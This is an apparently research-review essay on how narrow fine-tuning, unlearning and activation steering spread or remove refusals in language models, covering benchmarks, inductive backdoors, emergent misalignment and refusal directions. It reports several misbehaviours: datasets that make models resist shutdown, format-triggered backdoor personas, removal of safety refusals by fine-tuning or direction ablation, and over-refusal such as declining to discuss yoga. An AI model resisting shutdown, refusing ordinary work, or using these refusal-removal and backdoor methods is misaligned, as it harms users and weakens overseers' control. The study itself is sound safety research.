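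Fine-tuning seems to extend refusals to narrower concepts much better than the other methods, but its 7-point drop is not clean evidence of transfer because the training data included questions about these descendants. For each concept, the researchers used 20 questions about the concept and 20 about its descendants, with eight refusals for each question, so half of the 320 refusals were about descendants. A model trained to refuse questions about rivers may therefore have already been trained to refuse questions about the Nile. The test questions were new, but they may have covered descendants that were already in the training data.

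Two of the six worked examples in the longer prompt also concerned descendants, as did a quarter of the concept-related questions used to make the steering vectors. Only the plain instruction included no descendants, and its drop was 23 points. But that method involves no training, so the result shows how models interpret an instruction rather than how a trained refusal spreads. A better test would be to repeat the fine-tuning with every refusal example about the concept itself, using questions already in SELECT.

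### Does the model know that the Nile is a river?

A model might answer a question about the Nile because it fails to recognise the Nile as a river. To check this, Vasisht and colleagues asked each model whether each narrower concept was an instance, subtype or category of the one above it. For most models and methods, only about 35 per cent of the missed refusals involved a relation that the model got wrong. In the rest, the model identified the relevant relations correctly but still answered. Some of the models trained on beliefs also stated a belief correctly and then acted against it.

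The 35 per cent alone does not show how much the knowledge matters, because we would also need the same figure for the cases where the model did refuse. If models also got 35 per cent of those relations wrong, knowing the relation would make no difference to refusals, whereas if they got only 5 per cent wrong, it would make a large difference. This comparison would be the nearest thing in SELECT to an arm of the four-arm test without the link. A true arm of that kind would be hard to build, because it is hard to make a model forget a fact such as that the Nile is a river.

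Refusals also declined as the number of levels between the concept and its descendant increased. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rates with prompting and steering fell by 20 to 60 per cent between descendants one level down and those five levels down. With fine-tuning, the rates stayed the same or rose, perhaps because the training data included descendants.

The decline may not be due to distance alone. Only the broadest concepts, such as people or places, have descendants five levels below them, so narrower ones contribute only to the results at shorter distances. It is also harder to make a model refuse broad concepts in the first place, with refusal rates about 7 per cent lower for concepts at the first level than for those at the fifth. A fairer comparison would use the same broad concepts at every distance.

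### Siblings and parents

Supervised fine-tuning also caused the most unwanted refusals. Models trained this way refused 31 per cent of questions about siblings and ancestors, even though about five in six of their training examples were normal answers to questions on other concepts.

Vasisht and colleagues nevertheless judge that supervised fine-tuning best balances generalisation and specificity for single concepts, because its two scores are only 10 points apart, compared with 26 to 47 for prompting and steering. But the gap is a poor measure of balance, since a model that refused half of all questions at random would score 50 per cent on both.

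A better measure is the refusal rate for descendants minus the rate for siblings and ancestors, because a model that refuses at random scores zero. For the four models that received every method, the difference is 49 points with supervised fine-tuning, 47 with steering, 39 with the longer prompt, 33 with the plain instruction and 31 with preference optimisation. By this measure, fine-tuned models distinguish questions about the Nile from questions about oceans about as well as steered models do, and mainly differ in refusing both more often.

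Some models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. With the longer prompt, Gemma-2 2B refused 98 per cent of questions about descendants and 77 per cent of those about siblings and ancestors, so it was refusing most questions about nearby concepts. GPT-4o, given the same kind of prompt, refused 80 per cent of questions about descendants and 5 per cent of those about siblings and ancestors.

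SELECT combines siblings and ancestors in one score, although refusals mean different things in the two cases. If a model is trained to refuse questions about rivers, refusing a question about oceans, a sibling concept, is a mistake. But a question about the most scenic bodies of water in Europe, an ancestor concept, is partly about rivers, and a cautious model could reasonably decline it. Separate scores would show how many of the unwanted refusals are real mistakes.

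Unwanted refusals were more common when the trained concept was narrow. One likely reason is that narrow concepts resemble their sibling concepts more closely than broad ones do. For example, the Nile has more in common with the Thames than people have with places.

These results also don't measure general over-refusal. Researchers could measure it by testing whether a model trained to refuse questions about novels will discuss the Nile.

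### Combinations of concepts

Over-refusal was worse for combinations. After supervised fine-tuning, models refused 83 per cent of questions about the trained combination, 90 per cent about its descendants and 52 per cent about its siblings and ancestors. With steering, they refused 36 per cent of questions about siblings and ancestors.

These unwanted refusals are the closest thing in SELECT to refusal spreading by association. A model trained to refuse questions about bodies of water in England should still answer questions about bodies of water in Africa, or about England in general. If it refuses those too, it has learned to refuse the individual concepts as well as their combination. It would then avoid a harmless topic like England because that topic was paired with bodies of water in training.

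This still differs from the case of the hotel in Tarnholt, because each refused question contains both parts, so training has paired each part directly with a refusal.

Vasisht and colleagues warn that a model trained to refuse questions about terrorism might also start refusing questions about Islam because of stereotypes in its earlier training data. SELECT could not detect this because its hierarchies contain only "is a" links, and Islam is not a parent, child or sibling of terrorism. A benchmark would need to include associations as well as categories to detect this kind of spread.

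### Political views and semantic distance

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes models that were fine-tuned on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested on direct political questions, broader questions about their worldview, and a separate task that measured gender bias. The ideological shift became smaller as the questions moved further from the training topics, but the training still affected results on the gender-bias task.

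The same study trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on closely related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in other tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more easily than implanted facts do. This fits 1a3orn's finding that conversations expressing Catholic views led to refusals. However, the two sets of training data differed in subject as well as format, so the comparison does not show that the format made the difference.

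Fine-tuning on one topic can also shift a model's opinions on topics that seem remote from it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same political direction. Showing the model the same examples in a prompt also shifted its views in that direction, but less than fine-tuning did.

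People's opinions on economics and cultural taste often go together, so a model trained on a great deal of political writing may associate the two subjects closely. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, distinguishes neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics from neurons specific to one topic. Training that changes the shared neurons could shift the model's stance on topics that have little else in common.

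Refusals might spread less widely than opinions, because a refusal to discuss rivers doesn't belong to any familiar outlook. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) describes a direct way to measure how refusals change with distance. The experiment starts with more than 80,000 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Three models learn to refuse 47 of these that have many close neighbours in the dataset. Wang then tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at various distances, calculated from each model's own embeddings. No results seem to have been published yet.

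Even a clear decline in that experiment would be hard to attribute to topic alone. Jailbreaks vary in style as well as topic, so two role-playing prompts about unrelated crimes may be close together. Researchers could separate the effects of topic and style by writing each request in several styles and comparing changes of topic with changes of style.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) found that models became easier to jailbreak when the fine-tuning data resembled the original safety data.

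### How forgetting spreads

Studies of machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, give more detailed evidence on the effect of distance. They measure how far narrow training spreads, but not refusal, because an unlearned model gives wrong answers where a safety-trained one would decline.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, call the unintended changes a ripple effect. They define it as the average loss of accuracy at a given distance from the target:

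R(x) = average of [accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning], over all concepts at distance x

Their targets were 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For each topic, they found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and an AI model wrote about 353,000 questions on these articles. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B, each modified by one of eight unlearning methods.

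All eight methods reduced accuracy most on topics near the target. With one method, ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, while two others caused steep losses even on remote topics. ELM's curve was almost the same in three other model families. How forgetting spreads therefore seems to depend more on the training method than on the model.

SELECT shows a similar pattern for refusals. The concepts that models reliably refused often differed between training methods, but different models trained with the same method tended to succeed on the same concepts. A developer who wants to know how far refusals will spread may therefore learn more from tests of the same method on another model than from tests of another method on the same model.

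The unlearned models also lost much more accuracy on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concept. But the new questions may have been easier, since an AI model wrote them from facts in Wikipedia. If the conclusion is right, a developer who tests only the original questions could greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

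### Similar gradients predict spread better than similar meanings

Forgetting can also spread without following any obvious relation between topics. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and emails from the energy company Enron. When the model was then made to unlearn some people's personal details, it lost other people's details too. With one unlearning method, direct questions recovered under 1 per cent of the details in either group, but brief retraining brought back about 53 per cent in both.

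The researchers compared three possible predictors of which other details the model would forget. How closely people were connected through their emails did not correlate with forgetting (r = −0.05). The similarity of the model's internal representations had no meaningful correlation at the first layer and a weak one at the last (r = 0.36). Gradient similarity was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.73 for one unlearning method and 0.55 for another.

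A gradient is the direction in which a model's parameters would have to move to increase the loss on an example fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. If a model takes a small training step of size η on example y, the loss on another example x changes by approximately

−η · ⟨∇L(x), ∇L(y)⟩

where ∇L is the gradient and the angle brackets again denote the inner product. When the product is large and positive, learning y also makes the model better at x. Unlearning reverses the direction of the step, so the model gets worse at both. Two examples can therefore affect each other strongly without having similar meanings.

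Relations between topics may still matter in other cases. Knowing that two people exchanged emails doesn't help anyone work out their phone numbers, so there was little reason to expect forgetting to spread through the email network. Every question also used the same template, asking for a given detail about a given person. That could make the gradients similar and teach the model to stop answering such questions about anyone. Because the inner product depends on the gradients' size as well as their direction, some of the correlation may come from details that change easily under any training.

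There is also a theoretical reason to expect gradients to matter. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's other outputs. In simplified form,

change on other inputs ≥ C · γ² · average squared change on the training examples

Here C depends on properties of the model such as its smoothness. γ measures how strongly the parameter directions used by the training examples also affect the model's outputs on other inputs. If γ is well above zero, fine-tuning must change those outputs, even if the parameters hardly move. In experiments with linear models and simple neural networks, γ predicted these changes, but the distance between inputs did not.

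The proof assumes squared error rather than the loss used to train language models, and the bound weakens as the number of training examples grows. The experiments didn't include language models either. So the theory supports measuring gradients but can't be used to predict how far refusals will spread in a chatbot.

### Embedding distance and associative steps

The simplest way to estimate how far apart two topics are is to use an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two such lists, u and v, point in the same direction:

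cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The number of associative steps between two topics is the number of learned links connecting them, a separate measure from the distance between their embeddings. If documents have taught a model that the town of Tarnholt mines cinnabar, Tarnholt is one step from cinnabar, but its embedding would probably be closer to those of other mountain towns. The embedding of orpiment, another mineral, would be close to cinnabar's even if the model had never read anything that mentioned both.

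A separate embedding model, like the one Rinberg and colleagues used, also doesn't change when researchers teach the tested model a link. By its measure, Tarnholt is equally far from cinnabar in all four arms of the test, even though only two of the models have learned the connection. Wang avoids this problem by using each model's own embeddings, which training could change. But Chen and colleagues found weak correlations for internal representations, which suggests that even a model's own embeddings might predict spread poorly.

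Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, but a learned connection sometimes works in only one, as it did between Ducky's two habits.

Distances are hard to compare between subjects too. Rinberg and colleagues note that the 400th-closest article to influenza may still be about a related topic, while the 50th-closest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be less related. Words with several meanings also cause errors. The article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, was about a music album, and the sixth-closest was about blood oranges. When people compared two topics, they agreed with the rankings 85 to 97 per cent of the time if one was very close to the target and the other remote, but only at the level of chance if both were remote.

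Counting levels in a hierarchy gives whole numbers, but the levels aren't necessarily associative steps either. A model may associate the Nile more strongly with Egypt than with rivers, although Egypt is in a different branch. In studies of nodal distance in people, by contrast, the experimenter teaches each link in the chain. The RippleEdits benchmark for language models comes closer to this by following logical relations. For example, if an edit gives someone a new father, the benchmark tests whether the model also updates that person's siblings.

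An experiment could separate the effects of embedding distance and number of steps by varying one at a time. Researchers could invent three towns with nearly identical descriptions and connect them to cinnabar by one, two and three links, which would change the number of steps while keeping embedding distance almost constant. They could also connect cinnabar directly to another mineral, a town and a piece of music, which would vary the distance while keeping one step. Before any refusal training, they could compare the gradients for refusing questions about each topic with those for refusing questions about cinnabar, to test whether gradients can predict which links refusals will follow.

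## Narrow fine-tuning that changes answers on untrained topics

A language model learns most of its links between topics during pretraining. For example, it learns from ordinary text that certain bird names, inventions and borders belong to the same period. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on one of these, its answers about the others may change too.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, with three passes through the data. In each example, the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a name that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

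Other small datasets had similar effects. After training on the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, the model answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. After training to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, its answers to political questions favoured Israel. The researchers repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

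### A shared cause as the intermediate concept

In sensory preconditioning, the sound and the light are linked because they occurred together. An old bird name and the number 38 may never have appeared on the same page, but they are linked because a nineteenth-century speaker would probably use both. The nineteenth century is therefore the intermediate concept, acting as a shared cause of the trained and untrained answers.

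Betley and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If D is the training data and H is a hypothesis about who is speaking, then

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

A modern assistant would be very unlikely to produce these data. Even one that used an archaic name half the time would have only about a 2 × 10⁻⁶³ chance of doing so 208 times in a row, whereas a nineteenth-century speaker would do it routinely.

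However, P(D | H) is just as high for a third hypothesis, that the speaker is modern except when naming birds. The choice between this and the general hypothesis, that the speaker is from the nineteenth century, therefore depends on the prior, P(H). Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining favours the general hypothesis, because the pretraining data contain many nineteenth-century speakers and none who sound nineteenth-century only when naming birds. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which confining the bad behaviour to medicine required a larger change to the model's parameters than letting it spread.

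The same reasoning gives the probability of an answer on an untrained topic. Summing over the possible causes c,

P(answer | D) = Σ P(answer | c) · P(c | D)

So the training data must clearly indicate a cause, and that cause must make the new answer likely. The bird names meet both conditions. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation came after the fact, and they offer no general theory for predicting how training on a new dataset will change a model's answers.

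If the account also holds for refusals, they should spread more easily by category than by association. Someone who won't discuss cinnabar is probably worried about poisons, and would hesitate to discuss orpiment too. But few people with that worry would refuse to recommend a hotel in Tarnholt, even if they knew about the mine. A timid speaker might refuse all three questions, but would also refuse many unrelated ones, which the four-arm test would count as general over-refusal.

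Refusal training also usually includes harmless questions with helpful answers, which the bird dataset lacked. These make it less likely that the speaker is timid about everything. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. They gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97 per cent of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that format. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* similarly reports that preserving a model's default behaviour during training helps stop a new behaviour from spreading.

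### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. In the original experiment, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A shared cause would explain this, since someone who means harm would both write unsafe code and give dangerous advice.

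Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on losing refusals, so we shouldn't treat it as a measure of how refusals spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 7 per cent on a measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the version with safety training.

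### Sports teams and political opinions

The effect of the bird names makes sense in hindsight. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tried to predict such an effect in advance. Americans associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics, so Terry expected a model trained to support Southern teams to become more conservative and one trained to support coastal teams to become more liberal.

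The training data consisted of one question, "What's your favorite sports team?", answered with 99 Southern teams in one dataset and 98 coastal teams in the other. Terry fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each dataset, with four passes through the data. He then asked both copies and the original model nine preregistered questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage, immigration or the Republican Party. Each answer was a digit from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so the results don't depend on which answer the model happened to give.

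The original model gave one digit a probability of over 95 per cent on eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models' answers were much more spread out, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. Both fine-tuned models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original almost always gave 9. They often rated their support for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, at 0, whereas the original gave 5.

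But the two models changed in similar ways, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative. Both supported abortion, and both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did. Since the datasets differed mainly in region, the difference between the two models is the best measure of the regional association's effect. That difference was small on most questions, so most of the change must have come from something the datasets shared.

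Terry suggests two explanations for the changed political answers. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to take sides, since every training example expressed a definite preference, whereas the original model tends to say that an AI has no personal opinions. It may instead have made the models less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes defended the ratings, but at other times contradicted them or said they had meant another number. The coastal model once explained its support for abortion with a remark about taco ingredients. Training a third model on favourite colours would help, because if its political answers changed in the same way, the change would not depend on sport or region.

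The result is weaker evidence against shared causes than it may seem. A nineteenth-century speaker would almost certainly not say that there are 50 states, but a Southern football fan can hold any political view. If 60 per cent of Southern fans and 40 per cent of coastal fans would give a conservative answer to some question, even a model that had inferred the region with certainty should differ from its counterpart by only 20 percentage points. The data may also not have pointed clearly to a regional fan, because no real fan has almost a hundred favourite teams.

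The datasets may also have overlapped, because Terry describes the coastal teams only as coming from coastal states, and several Southern states, such as Florida and South Carolina, have a coast. If they did, the two models would have learned some of the same preferences. Each model seems to come from a single training run, which makes a small regional effect hard to detect.

Even so, the experiment gives reason not to forecast spread from a known association alone. The association between region and politics is real and appears many times in the training data of any model this size, yet it didn't predict the direction of the change. Graham and colleagues did find that training on slanted answers about economics moved a model's other opinions in the expected direction, but those training examples were already political. For Tarnholt and cinnabar, confirming that a model has learned the link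 is therefore not enough to predict that refusals will spread along it.

### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and models predict the effects of narrow fine-tuning on untrained topics. They used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 examples, that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight behaviours unrelated to their content, including a nineteenth-century persona and resistance to being shut down.

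The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check answered correctly in 63 per cent of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of these counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86 per cent.

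The 86 per cent score overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasting skill, because about two-thirds of the 64 datasets made the model trained on them resist shutdown. Predicting resistance every time would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than the human experts scored. GPT-5.6 Sol often predicted resistance when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause. Naming that behaviour is a better test of forecasting skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent for the human experts and 12.5 per cent by chance. The datasets were selected partly because other AI models had trouble predicting their effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict.

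The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Many of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, and Ye and colleagues believe this happened because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with these questions. This resembles Terry's suggestion that his models had learned to express opinions. If Ye and colleagues are right, fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can reduce some kinds of refusal as a side effect, which is another reason to include the link-only arm in the four-arm test.

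The effects also depend on the model. Ye and colleagues used a model of 1.7 billion parameters to find all their datasets, and 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect in all five other models tested. Only 53 per cent did so among datasets whose effect three AI auditors had all failed to predict. Some datasets didn't have the same effect even when the researchers trained the same model again. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Two models that have learned the same associations may therefore still generalise differently from the same examples.

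Forecasts are more successful once someone has measured the spread between two particular domains. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* expresses the straight-line relationship between a trait's rates in two domains as

Φ⁻¹(rate in the untrained domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to the probit scale, and α and β are specific to the pair of domains. When the researchers trained models to give unsafe medical advice, for example, a single line across five models accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice about do-it-yourself projects. Predicting a model that had not been used to fit the line was harder. The line then typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 per cent in unsafe advice.

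The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so the unsafe behaviour spread less only when the models learned it less well. Updating only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. But none of this helps with a pair of domains that nobody has measured, and a developer who hasn't noticed a link between two domains usually won't have measured them.

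Another approach is to examine the training data before using it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted changes in behaviour from training data in which searches by keyword and meaning had found nothing. In one task involving pandas, it predicted a rate of 23 per cent, but the actual rate after training was 63 per cent. The method could still give useful warning that behaviour will change, but it can't yet reliably estimate by how much.

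### Removing refusals in one domain

All these studies measured opinions, personas or harmful advice. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured refusals, but they studied the effect of removing refusals rather than adding them. They trained two finished chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to stop refusing requests in one domain, either cybersecurity or a category called safety, and then counted refusals in seven domains.

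The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, with Mistral first and Qwen second. For the last column, the researchers again removed refusals about safety, but also trained the models on refusals from the other domains and on ordinary harmless examples. The last row covers the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Domain | Before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, other refusals retained |
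|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 / 93 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 13 | 70 / 55 |
| Safety | 94 / 98 | 64 / 91 | 37 / 18 | 41 / 16 |
| Bias | 97 / 100 | 95 / 95 | 40 / 62 | 57 / 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 71 | 94 / 83 |
| Medical and legal | 46 / 42 | 40 / 42 | 17 / 33 | 26 / 38 |
| Sensitive content | 23 / 35 | 24 / 25 | 17 / 7 | 33 / 12 |
| Privacy | 28 / 32 | 28 / 32 | 10 / 25 | 18 / 25 |
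| Harmless questions | 42 / 52 | 45 / 47 | 35 / 11 | 38 / 18 |

Removing refusals about cybersecurity had a fairly narrow effect. Mistral's refusal rate for safety fell by 30 percentage points and Qwen's for sensitive content by about 10, but most other rates barely changed. Removing refusals about safety had a much broader effect. Refusal rates for cybersecurity fell almost as far as if the researchers had targeted them directly, and those for bias fell by 57 points in Mistral and 38 in Qwen.

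The spread was not symmetrical, and one likely reason is that "safety" is a much broader category than cybersecurity. The researchers took the safety prompts from four general collections of harmful requests, and an AI model sorted them by domain. Training a model to comply with such varied prompts may teach it to comply with harmful requests in general. If so, the loss of refusals about cybersecurity is barely indirect. Del Pinal and colleagues' results on harassment and weapons raised the same problem in the other direction. Mushtaq and colleagues also found that domains lost more refusals when their internal representations overlapped more with those of the targeted domain.

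Mistral lost about two-thirds of its refusals on privacy prompts, though the fall was only 18 points because it refused just 28 per cent of those prompts to begin with. Its refusals of toxic prompts barely changed, falling from 100 per cent to 97. Whatever made Mistral refuse toxic prompts evidently didn't depend much on its other refusals.

The retained examples restored some of the lost refusals. Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity returned to their original level and Qwen's recovered about half of what they had lost, while refusals about safety stayed low, as intended. Recovery was weaker for bias. A different removal method, used with retained examples, brought Mistral's refusals about bias back to 96 per cent, but it also raised refusals about cybersecurity to 99 per cent, well above the original 67. The retained examples were therefore teaching new refusals as well as protecting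 old ones, as we would expect from refusal training.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but "loss of refusals" would be a clearer name. They measured whether models answered harmful requests, not whether they gave harmful responses to harmless ones, and a model can do either without the other.

### Refusals that survive helpful-only training

Some developers try to create a helpful-only model by removing refusals in every domain at once. Researchers use such models to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five of these models and found that the removal was often incomplete.

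Most of the five models complied with almost all harmful requests. But the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Jinx, a model based on Qwen3-32B, still declined some questions on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so its developers had evidently removed one type of refusal without fully removing another.

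Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when a user questioned them about a harmful answer they had just given. They had learned to comply without learning to approve of complying. The reverse happened in earlier experiments, where models endorsed a rule and then broke it when they had to act. The regret again suggests that the requests a model refuses can differ from the ones it disapproves of.

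Because the training behind existing models was mostly unknown, the researchers also trained their own on examples of compliance with harmful requests. The examples were all in English, but the models based on Qwen complied with harmful requests in Chinese too. They also refused fewer questions about Chinese politics, although the simplest version of the training contained nothing about censorship. Poison and Chinese politics have little in common, so the most obvious link between them is that the original model refused to discuss both.

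As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on the same amount of harmless data, and these models still complied with few harmful requests. So the spread came from the examples of compliance rather than from fine-tuning itself. This also limits how far we can extend Ye and colleagues' suggested explanation. Harmless training may make a model more willing to discuss being shut down without making it help with a crime.

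The study also found that when researchers taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, some of the models often refused harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to refuse. This supports 1a3orn's reason for avoiding subjects such as bomb-making.

### Does removal tell us about acquisition?

For very small changes to a model, refusals that disappear together also appear together, because reversing a training step also reverses its effect on other examples. If an update slightly lowers refusals in two domains, applying it in reverse would slightly raise them in both.

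But real training takes many steps, and experiments that remove refusals start from different models than experiments that teach them. Mushtaq and colleagues started with models that already refused in all seven domains, possibly through a shared mechanism. Disabling a shared mechanism affects every refusal that relies on it. A model learning its first refusals may develop a general mechanism or one specific to the topic, and removal experiments can't show which.

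Experiments that train a model to refuse give more direct evidence, and their results vary. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse manipulative political requests, and it became much more likely to refuse other harmful requests, as well as many harmless ones. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also found that refusal spread broadly, but with far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. They used refusals from a single category, crime, to modify under 5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters. The refusal rate rose from 42 to 84 per cent on harmful prompts about crime, from 32 to 84 per cent on WildJailbreak (a general set of harmful prompts), and only from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent on harmless prompts. Some of the WildJailbreak prompts probably also concerned crime, so we can't tell how much of that increase came from other categories.

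Refusals can also stay very narrow. In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained five models on the same 256 harmful queries, but added an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 answers associated with one keyword, which differed for each model. When tested on harmless questions that sounded harmful, each model complied less often if the question contained its own keyword, and about as often as before if it contained one of the others. The training answers without an explicit refusal may have taught each model to limit its refusals to its own keyword.

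Studies in which models acquire refusals show that refusals can spread, but studies that remove refusals add little evidence for this. Neither kind of study tests a learned association like the one between Tarnholt and cinnabar. The seven domains in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment are all types of risky request, and every model already had whatever links pretraining gave it.

Removal could still be useful as a second stage in such a test. Suppose a model has learned to refuse questions about cinnabar and now also refuses to recommend hotels in Tarnholt. Researchers could remove the refusals about cinnabar and ask about the hotels again, which is like extinguishing a rat's fear of the light before playing the sound. If the model still refused, its refusal about Tarnholt would not depend on the refusals about cinnabar, as mediated learning allows. If it stopped refusing, the researchers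 would need to rule out a general loss of refusals like the one in Mushtaq and colleagues' models. To do so, they could also train the model at the start to refuse questions about an unrelated topic, such as lock-picking, and remove only those refusals in a second copy. The refusals about Tarnholt should survive in that copy if they depend on the refusals about cinnabar.

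## What model internals show about how refusal spreads

When Mushtaq and colleagues removed a model's refusals in one domain, the model also lost refusals in others, possibly because the refusals shared an internal mechanism. Researchers can look for such a mechanism in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for each token, and we can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

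### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each token between the user's instruction and the reply, then kept the vector that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts. This vector is the refusal direction. Adding it to an activation x gives x + r. Removing it gives

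x − ⟨x, r̂⟩ · r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and the inner product ⟨x, r̂⟩ measures how far x points in the refusal direction.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with harmless prompts averaging (1, 2) and harmful ones (4, 6). The difference between the averages is r = (3, 4), which scaled to length 1 is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a question about hotels has activation x = (2, 1), its refusal score ⟨x, r̂⟩ is 2.0, close to the harmless average of 2.2. Adding r moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the score to 7.0, close to the harmful average of 7.2. Removing the original activation's component along r̂ instead moves it to (0.8, −0.6), with a score of zero.

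In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous". So a model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. If a model declined to recommend a hotel in Tarnholt and cited the mercury there, it might have made up the reason afterwards.

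Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, but they found it by averaging over harmful instructions on many topics. Averaging emphasises what the refusals have in common, so it could obscure components specific to each kind of refusal.

### Different directions with similar effects

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets covered subjects such as hate speech and crime. Others contained incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

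Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on refusal rates. The researchers chose test prompts so that, before steering, each model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In most cases, steering raised both rates to 90 per cent or more. Models steered this strongly refuse nearly everything, so the results can't reveal much about differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did vary. For example, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while those from hate speech and similar topics produced moral judgements.

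Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
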